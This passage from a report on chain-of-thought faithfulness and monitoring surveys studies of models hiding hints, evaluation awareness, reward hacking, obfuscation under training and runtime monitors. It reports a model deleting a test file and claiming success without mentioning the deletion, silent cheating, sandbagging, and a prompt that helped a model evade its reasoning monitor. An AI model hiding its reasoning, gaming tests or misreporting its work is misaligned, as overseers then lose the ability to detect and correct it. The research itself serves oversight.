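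*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined where models mention a hint, using 10,506 cases in which the hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models (ones anyone can download). In 55.4% of cases the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who saw only the answers would have found a mention in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who also saw the reasoning. The study searched the reasoning for keywords, so it may have counted models that repeated the hint without admitting that it affected them. Even so, the difference is a strong argument for giving investigators the raw chain of thought, which companies often withhold.

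*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole test, arguing that leaving out a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, because nobody can turn everything a network computes into a step-by-step story. That is a fair objection to calling the rest of the reasoning false. But if the hint decided the answer, an explanation of why the model chose A needs to mention the hint.

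Misleading reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) collected solutions in which a model reached its answer by a plainly illogical step and presented the step as sound. They then asked the models to check the same solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning turned off, found an illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases, which suggests it could recognise the fault. But Claude also reported illogical steps in 40 other solutions, out of 69 in total, where people had confirmed no such shortcut, which weakens this evidence.

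### When a model has to write in order to think

A hint such as "the answer is A" takes no effort to use, so the model has no need to write about it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), distinguish two roles that written reasoning can have. It is a rationalisation when the model could have answered without it, and a computation when the model needs it to reach the answer. They and METR argue that people can learn much more from reasoning of the second kind. The argument has four premises:

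1. A model can do only a limited number of successive steps of work before it produces its next token.
2. For a task that takes more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.
3. It writes those results in language that people can understand.
4. Serious misconduct, such as planning sabotage or writing code to fool a grader, usually takes that many steps.

It follows that an agent will usually leave readable evidence of serious misconduct, even if its reasoning leaves out other things.

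Researchers can check whether a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting the text short or altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that a changed answer doesn't prove the model relied on the text alone, because the network may also have done other computation internally.

METR tested the argument with harder clues. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers that were impractical to guess. METR then added a clue, so a model that got the answer right had almost certainly used it. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer. Others had to be worked out, such as a report on a program that accepted a value only if seven times the value, minus 12, equalled 37. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning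 if the model could almost never solve the clue when made to answer immediately.

METR's result depended on how it defined faithfulness. Under a strict definition, the model had to acknowledge using a clue, and the models did not do this reliably even for complex clues. Under a relaxed definition, the model only had to show every major step of working out the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test, and it wasn't sure about those.

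In one prompt, METR told the model to think like a caveman who gets answers from the trees and stars. The model wrote that it had counted the stars, but it also wrote out the arithmetic that led from the clue to the answer. A reader could see how it had reached the number, even though it gave a false source for it. For reconstruction, METR's result is therefore good evidence that reasoning shows how a model did something difficult, but much weaker evidence that it shows why.

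METR also had OpenAI's o3 guess from the problem, the reasoning and the answer whether a model had used a clue. Its guesses were right for 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. Detection would probably be harder in practice. Only the runs with clues involved problems that the model couldn't solve, so o3 may have told the runs apart by other differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tended to ignore clues, so METR had to push it to use them with an unnatural prompt.

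Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Google's Gemini models. According to METR (2025), in one of the team's tests the models could not hide their reasoning about a second subject from a monitor without a significant loss of accuracy.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) repeated Emmons and colleagues' hint experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5. Their simple hints gave the wrong answer directly, while the complex ones encoded it. For example, a complex hint might say that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, this is 26 mod 4 = 2, so the hint points to C.

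With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint wrote out the decoding. The experiment used 60 questions for each model, so the small differences are uncertain. It also can't show whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't decode them silently or because they were less inclined to cheat once they had to reason about it.

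How well a model works without written reasoning also depends on the task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers without it, but most of the other models could not. A company therefore can't assume that the results of testing one model's reasoning will hold for the next model.

Dhoot and Hao found that models usually wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. In every combination of model and task, fewer than 30% of the runs that followed the hint failed to mention it. This is encouraging for current models, but if they write out this reasoning only from habit, further training could remove the habit.

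### Causes missing from necessary reasoning

Even when a model must reason in writing to complete a task, a factor that needs no written reasoning can affect its answer. For instance, a model may need to work through a patient's laboratory results in writing but let the patient's age affect its diagnosis without mentioning it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases.

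In their clearest example, the model Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from 22 facts about a patient. They counted its reasoning as necessary if it gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time when forced to answer immediately. They then deleted one fact from the record and sampled at least a thousand new chains of thought to see how often the model was still right. From the two rates they calculated

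R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact included and p₀ is the share without it. R is the smallest share of the correct answers that must have depended on the fact. If, to take invented figures, the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, R is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. Faithful reasoning would then use the patient's sex in at least 20% of the correct answers.

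In the real data, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact. Bürger and colleagues had a language model label whether each chain of thought used the fact. For each failure, they then checked by hand ten chains labelled as not using it, and agreed with every label.

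They also checked whether the model had added the missing fact only after completing its written reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore come earlier, by changing what the model wrote.

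These results are compatible with METR's. Models needed several steps to decode METR's complex clues, but a patient's sex can influence a judgement at any point without the model having to work anything out. METR had warned that simple influences, such as an applicant's protected characteristics when a model reviews a CV, may not appear in the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a cause will reliably appear only if the model has to spend several successive steps on the cause itself. They tested only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so nobody knows how common such omissions are in the largest models.

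An agent's plan to break into a server is likely to appear in its reasoning because the plan needs many steps. But an inclination to finish the task by any means, or a suspicion that someone is grading the run, may affect every step without appearing in the reasoning.

### Work that leaves no text

Recent evidence also weakens the premise that models can do little without writing. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models meaningless filler text, such as a list of animals or numbers, to process before they answered. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the answer, but it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on simple tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without doing worse on its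 main task or showing any of that work in its output.

The model's use of the extra tokens to calculate can't explain every case, though it is the most natural explanation. Some kinds of filler made models less accurate. In one test, Qwen3-235B improved even when the filler tokens had no access to the question, so it could not have been working on the question while processing them. Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler would let a model hide real misconduct from a monitor.

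Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview also gains a little from filler, but that the calculations it does during filler must be almost entirely parallel, with many running separately at once. In ordinary reasoning, each step uses the result of the one before. Anthropic concludes that if a subject is not legibly discussed in Mythos Preview's reasoning, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about it. This assumes that the text contains no hidden code, so Anthropic tested that by training two copies of the base model on 9,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and one with a paraphrase. The two copies had very similar scores, which suggests that the exact wording carried little hidden information, at least in mathematics.

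Nobody has established how much current models can do without written reasoning on the tasks that matter most. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it, but the public report leaves out some details. In December 2025, Redwood Research estimated how long a person would need for the problems that a model has a 50% chance of solving without written reasoning. It used easy mathematics problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times. Deciding to underperform on a test, known as sandbagging, may take far less work than solving a mathematics problem, and Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging may not need much sequential reasoning.

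### Suspicions that Mythos Preview did not write down

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Anthropic reports evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

Anthropic first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. It then used an activation verbaliser, which turns activations into words, at the start of each of the model's turns. A grader looked for signs of suspicion in these descriptions, which Anthropic also compared with what the model had written. 83.0% of turns showed no sign of suspicion, written or unwritten. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and the remaining 7.6% showed some suspicion, which in most cases the model had not written down.

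The 29% appears to be a share of conversations, since 71.3% of conversations had no unwritten suspicion. The rate is higher for conversations than for turns because the model has several chances to become suspicious in each conversation. If each turn independently had a 7% chance of suspicion, about 30% of five-turn conversations would include at least one suspicious turn.

In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its reasoning it discussed the danger of nuclear proliferation. The verbaliser described the exchange as a safety evaluation. A person reading the transcript would attribute the refusal to concern about proliferation, and might be right, but the model's suspicion that it was being tested could also have contributed.

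Some of these suspicions may be false alarms from the verbaliser. A second method of reading the activations agreed with it only weakly. As a control, Anthropic applied the verbaliser to about 2,700 turns of real coding work by its staff, and it reported suspicion of being tested in only seven (0.3%). It evidently doesn't report suspicion indiscriminately, though Anthropic notes that it might raise more false alarms in real conversations with higher stakes.

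Some evidence suggests that the suspicions affected behaviour. When Anthropic weakened an earlier version of the model's internal signals associated with being tested, that version cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. If a suspicion helps produce a refusal, reasoning that leaves it out omits a cause of the refusal, whether or not the model meant to hide it.

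The problem has continued in later models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 has significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and that the model does not always put these into words. AISI found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but it counted only what the model wrote, so the model may have suspected a test more often.

### Which parts of a reconstruction are most exposed

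Unfaithful reasoning does the least damage to an account of what an agent did, because investigators can check that account against other records. An account of how the agent did it is also fairly safe when the work was difficult, because the agent probably had to write down the main steps, and its actions have to fit them.

Conclusions about why an agent acted are the most vulnerable to gaps in its written reasoning. Many motives are simple enough to influence an agent without any written steps, and actions often fit several motives equally well. The absence of a motive from a transcript is therefore only weak evidence that the agent didn't have it. Suppose that 30% of agents in some situation suspect they are being tested, and that a fifth of those write it down. If a transcript doesn't mention a test, the probability that the agent suspected one falls only from 30% to about 26%.

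*Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, argues that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, and that people should ask how well they can detect particular behaviour from what they observe. That standard is sensible for a monitor, which only has to flag the behaviour, but investigators deciding what to fix also need to know the cause.

Written reasoning can leave out a lot, as it did in one run from Mythos Preview's training. Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files, and the prompt mentioned that most of its reward would come from passing them. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported that all five targets passed without mentioning the deletion. The tool calls show the deletion. In its reasoning, the model argued that removing a file is different from modifying one and that the file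 was redundant. The reasoning never mentioned grading, but the verbaliser's descriptions included worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Anthropic did not test whether this worry affected the model's behaviour. The argument about the file may have been the real reason for the deletion or an excuse for it, and someone would have to rerun the task without the line about the reward to find out.

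## How training can make reasoning harder to read

Whether a model writes down its reasons depends partly on how its developer trained it. Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely, including the chain of thought. If the grader looks only at the result, writing "I'll just edit the test" in the chain of thought doesn't lower the score. If the grader also penalises that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty either by leaving the test alone or by omitting the sentence.

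In an invented example, a coding agent gets one point when the tests pass and loses one point when a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning. Honest work passes the tests 20% of the time, and cheating always passes them.

| What the agent does | Average score, no penalty | Average score, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works honestly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

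The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, so the agent may cheat less at first. But if it ever cheats without mentioning it, it gets the full point, and training reinforces that. If the monitor caught a share q of the silent cheating from other clues, silent cheating would score 1 − q on average, so honest work would score higher only if q were above 80%.

### OpenAI's experiment

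Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first clear demonstration in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks with flaws that let it pass the tests without writing working code. When the reward depended only on test results, the model learned to exploit the flaws and often said so in its reasoning, so GPT-4o, a weaker model, could catch most of the cheating by reading it. They then repeated the training with GPT-4o's verdict on the reasoning as part of the reward.

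A little of this pressure helped. With more training, the agent still cheated at a significant rate, but it no longer wrote about its intention to cheat, and the GPT-4o monitor missed most of the cheating. A developer who watched only the monitor's alarms would have thought the problem was solved. Baker and colleagues recommended keeping strong training pressure off the chain of thought, even though this means giving up some improvement in behaviour. They called this lost improvement a "monitorability tax", where monitorability means how well people can detect a behaviour from what a model writes and does.

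This kind of obfuscation makes any later reconstruction less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats in 30% of runs and mentions it in 90% of those. If a transcript doesn't mention cheating, there is about a 4% chance that the agent cheated. If after training the agent cheats just as often but mentions it in only 5% of cheating runs, that chance rises to about 29%.

The experiment used one model and one family of tasks, with a monitor weaker than the agent. Skaf and colleagues found a related effect in a simpler setting, in *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* (2025). When they penalised particular strings that a model was using to work out its answers, the model substituted other strings and kept the same method. It also replaced related strings that it had not seen in training.

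### Pressure that arrives indirectly

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) lists several ways training can still affect it indirectly. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give acceptable-looking answers can change both. If human raters see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings and therefore the grader that developers build from them, even if that grader never sees any reasoning. Developers also use monitors to find and repair training tasks that models cheat on, but tasks where models cheat without admitting it in their reasoning are more likely to stay in use.

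In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori and colleagues found that reasoning could become obfuscated even when training graded only the output. They gave two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also write safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely to follow, so training reinforces both. Their remedies were to have separate models write the reasoning and the answer, and to apply the penalty for a bad output only to the text of the output. These gave a better trade-off between readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training, though the experiments were on a much smaller scale than the training of a commercial model.

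Training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and this spillover may matter more than grading the reasoning directly. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this mainly to Claude not distinguishing sharply between its reasoning and its answers, so that training on one can affect the other.

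Models can also inherit habits from their predecessors. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Grading gave some of the earliest models an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and this may still affect models several generations later.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have exposed reasoning to graders without meaning to. Redwood Research describes three cases at Anthropic. The company exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, from 2025, because it seems not to have been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this. A technical error then exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Another error affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview and had gone unnoticed while Anthropic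 trained Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The 8% came from office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks some effect is plausible. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly complete a second task, the success rate in runs with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The increase could equally be due to the model's greater general ability.

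The larger error should have been easy to find. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has only about a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing none. To notice the error, someone would have had to look at exactly what the graders received and know that it should not include reasoning. The error that affected under 0.01% of episodes would have had at most a 1% chance of appearing in the same sample. For such rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test in which engineers change only the reasoning in a transcript and check whether the reward changes.

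Anthropic traced the exposure to several misconfigurations in its training software. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system that runs them, and required rewards and environments to follow a common specification. It also added protections against grading reasoning. It flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults of all kinds and reinstated them only after repairs.

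Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of grading a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI then built a system to detect graded reasoning, ran it on past training, and found that it had made the same mistake. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the grader that saw the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Evidently, even well-informed outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its graders from seeing the reasoning.

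OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. The grader's access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference in that measure. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning, and various amounts of this training did not noticeably change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of those experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had.

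Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news had raised. Its remaining doubt is about rare statements. OpenAI's comparison could have missed a grader that gave a different verdict 1% of the time because of the reasoning. If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the number affected could be as high as

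10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens.

That might be enough to teach a model not to mention something it rarely wrote about, such as a wish for power, without changing the rest of its reasoning. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed such statements. OpenAI's experiments don't resolve this, because training may change a rare admission faster or slower than it changes a confident tone.

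### Compressed reasoning

Reasoning can become hard to read even when training puts no pressure on a model to hide anything. When the reward depends only on results, training doesn't favour ordinary English over private shorthand, and Korbak and colleagues expect more training of this kind to move reasoning further from ordinary English. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had to mark some passages whose meaning they weren't sure of.

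OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People could generally still follow it, but more phrases had no clear meaning. AISI also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less readable in later turns of a long task, where an investigator is most likely to need it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score reasoning on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes all the steps needed to reach the answer). This takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. A language model may follow shorthand that a person can't, though, so a high score wouldn't guarantee that people can read the text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*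 (2025) suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning. Investigators would need a way to check the translation, since a fluent but wrong one could be more misleading than the original.

Reasoning can also get too short to be useful. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's mainly because Astra wrote less of it, and sometimes almost nothing. Much of the difference, but not all, disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI calls this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't consider it proof of deliberate hiding.

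### Reasoning without text

A standard language model passes each token through its layers once, which limits how many successive steps it can do before it has to write something. Some newer designs can do more reasoning steps without writing any text. A looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs its internal numbers through some of its layers several times. Other experimental models feed their internal numbers back in as the next input, in place of a word. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

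Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had used recurrent depth, which reduces the computing power needed for each prompt, in part of Astra, and that safety experts were alarmed. AISI's tests on competition mathematics problems without written reasoning show why. Sol could solve half of the problems that would take a person about 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that would take 30.9 minutes, nearly nine times as long. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

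The cause is in dispute. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain why Astra can control its reasoning better than earlier models. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the change, but argues that monitorability has dropped too far below the earlier trend for ability to be the only cause. It names recurrent depth as one contributor, and suggests that training data may now include many descriptions of companies monitoring reasoning. OpenAI's staff know things about the training that outsiders don't, but they have an interest in defending a design that saves money. The most direct test would be training a comparable model without the loops, which would be very expensive.

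### How well models can control their reasoning

A model that can control its reasoning could also remove signs of misconduct from it. Researchers measure this ability, called controllability, by asking a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters.

The results in early 2026 were reassuring. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues describe 14,076 such tasks in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instruction 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that the 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, and that their reasoning often included remarks about failing to comply. Larger models had more control, but control declined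 as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold during the training of one small open model, which suggested that more reinforcement learning might keep reasoning honest.

Astra reversed the pattern about six months later. The table covers reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, because length strongly affects the score.

| Model | Share of instructions followed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
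| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. AISI's separate test gave higher figures, 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to think about something else, so it described a sunlit desk and then answered a trivia question correctly.

A model that can follow such an instruction does not necessarily tend to hide things. But in a test where OpenAI had told Astra to attack a decoy system, Astra wrote much less reasoning when it learned that someone was monitoring its reasoning, even though nobody had asked it to conceal anything.

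OpenAI infers that Astra can hide misconduct mainly when the misconduct needs no written reasoning. In its test, OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematics problems that Astra could solve only with written reasoning, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that much of the reasoning behind a harmful plan looks innocent by itself, so a model could write it down without revealing the plan, as long as it never mentioned the plan itself. This is a good objection, because the monitor in OpenAI's test was looking for unrelated mathematics, while investigators often don't know what to look for.

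The decline seems to be continuing. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra to be better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* is a position paper by 41 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. They see an opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning. Training constantly pushes a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, but it shapes the reasoning mainly by whether that reasoning leads to good results. The reasoning may therefore reveal intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models also need to write out their work on hard tasks, and often do so on easier ones from habit. The researchers call the opportunity fragile because further training, direct grading of the reasoning or a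 new architecture could remove it.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if the reasoning becomes less readable, or explain publicly why it chose a design that reasons without text. The paper makes no recommendation about showing raw reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies would then be under pressure to make it look respectable.

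A developer who leaves reasoning ungraded may see a model plan to deceive someone and still not train against the plan. The developer also gives up possible benefits, since grading the steps of reasoning might make models safer or help people supervise work whose results are hard to check. Korbak and colleagues accept this, and say a small loss of monitorability could be justified if such training made a model's behaviour dramatically better.

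A developer that can detect cheating from a model's actions and results can penalise it directly and leave the reasoning alone. Otherwise, the developer has no good way to tell whether grading the reasoning stopped the model from cheating or only from admitting it. Grading reasoning is therefore riskiest when cheating is hard to detect by other means, which is also when developers are most tempted to do it. This argument is weaker for reasoning that is only long-winded or mistaken, because a model has less to gain from disguising it.

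Readable reasoning can also create false confidence. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model may do harmful reasoning internally while writing harmless text, and recommend monitoring reasoning only in addition to other safety methods. Redwood Research adds that campaigners and company staff shouldn't focus too much on preventing direct grading, because spillover and inheritance may do more damage.

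Developers have done part of what the paper recommended. OpenAI published a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and began reporting controllability with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also has a standing commitment not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning of its leading models. Anthropic doesn't train its models against monitors that read their reasoning, apart from the accidental exposure and some filtering of transcripts from earlier models. But Redwood notes that Anthropic relies little on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe, and hadn't made keeping reasoning readable a top priority.

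Astra was a test case for the request to use these measurements in release decisions. OpenAI reported the decline and released the model anyway, because its tests showed that Astra respected safety limits more often than Sol did. It promised not to accept further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It is also looking into reading models' activations and training models to confess. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from reading its chain of thought. That evidence is weaker than the same results would have been for Sol, because Astra is better at controlling what it writes there.

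## Monitoring reasoning while the agent runs

If a developer's models still write readable reasoning, the developer can have a program read that reasoning while the agent works and try to stop the agent before it does harm. The program, called a monitor, is usually a language model or a smaller classifier. It looks for much the same signs as a program that scans old transcripts, but it may have only minutes or seconds to find them. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded this kind of monitoring after the incidents of July 2026.

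### Lead time

A monitor anticipates a harmful act if its warning comes early enough for someone to stop the act. The lead time is what remains after everyone has responded:

lead time = time of the harmful act − time when the agent stops.

If the lead time is negative, the monitor did not prevent the harm, although it may have revealed it sooner than a later review would have.

A positive lead time requires the agent to write down its intention before it acts, the monitor to read that passage in time and interpret it correctly, and a person or program to respond.

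*Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming* argues that an agent has to plan in writing to achieve difficult harmful goals. If so, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning should get the longest warning of the acts that need the most planning. But an agent can delete the wrong folder in a single step, with no more reasoning than "clean up the old files".

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to move a customer database to a new server. At 09:10 the agent writes that it will use an administrator password it has found, finish the copy and delete the original. It logs in with the password at 09:12 and deletes the original at 09:40, although the copy is incomplete.

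| Type of monitoring | What happens | Lead time before the deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking monitor, which checks each action before it runs | Refuses the login at 09:12 | 28 minutes, if the agent gives up |
| Alert during the run | The monitor takes 4 minutes, an engineer takes 6 to open the alert and 10 to decide, and the halt takes 1, so the agent stops at 09:31 | 9 minutes |
| Review after the run | A nightly scan finds the deletion at 02:00 | None; the scan is more than 16 hours late |

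If the engineer had needed 20 minutes to decide, the agent would have stopped at 09:41, a minute too late. A blocking monitor avoids this delay, but it slows every action and interrupts legitimate work whenever it raises a false alarm.

### Controlled tests

Monitors catch more cheating when they can read an agent's reasoning, at least if training has not taught the agent to hide it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that reading the reasoning was far more effective on their coding tasks than reading only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning also exposed models that were deceiving users or giving up on hard problems.

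*Monitoring Monitorability* extended the comparison with three types of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In a process test, they use problems with only a few known solutions and check whether the reasoning reveals which one the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to detect something about the result, such as whether the model cheated. OpenAI found that monitors limited to actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. It judged most leading reasoning models fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

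Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released many of these tests, with code for a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases cleared).

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no harmless cases. But the score doesn't show how many false alarms a company would have to handle. A monitor that catches 95% of true cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.855, and so does one that catches 90% and clears 95%. On 10,000 harmless runs, the first would raise 1,000 false alarms and the second 500.

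AISI's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5, reported in Anthropic's system card for the model, were less encouraging. AISI gave the model an ordinary task together with a harmful side task, and had monitors look for the side task. Against a weak monitor that read only actions, Mythos 5 completed the side task more than 60% of the time, and the monitor's AUROC was below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some cases. Mythos 5 could often do both tasks without written reasoning, though its attacks then tended to be less subtle.

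AISI also measured how well the models could control their reasoning. Mythos 5 followed the instructions 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. These scores are much higher than those OpenAI reported for other models earlier in the year, partly because AISI improved the prompt's wording, which greatly raised the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

Anthropic saw the same effect on SHADE-Arena, its own test of secret side tasks, with Opus 4.6 as the monitor. Mythos 5 almost never finished the side task undetected when the monitor could read its reasoning, but did so 14.4% of the time when the monitor could not. Anthropic then searched for a prompt that would help the model evade the monitor, and found one that made it reason in a rigid template with no room to discuss the side task. With this prompt, Mythos 5 succeeded 9.2% of the time even though the monitor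 could read everything it wrote. The prompt therefore removed about two thirds of the benefit of letting the monitor read the reasoning.

AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic agreed that it was harder to monitor than the recent Opus models, but judged it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. AISI used simple tasks, and monitors unlike the ones Anthropic runs. It also tried impossible tasks meant to elicit cheating, but could not draw firm conclusions, partly because the model might have recognised the test. On process tests, Mythos 5 looked about as easy to monitor as other Claude models, so a model can show its work on a physics problem and still be able to leave a side task out of its reasoning. Anthropic reports weak evidence that the newer Mythos 5.1 may also be harder to monitor.

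A monitor that reads only a model's visible messages can miss sabotage that the model's reasoning reveals, as a separate result from UK AISI illustrates. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage begun earlier in the transcript, it reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These experiments mostly ask whether a monitor can interpret a record correctly. They reveal little about whether it would do so in time.

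### Would the new monitors have caught the incidents?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity in the Hugging Face case and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI does not identify the activity, but its list of events narrows the possibilities.

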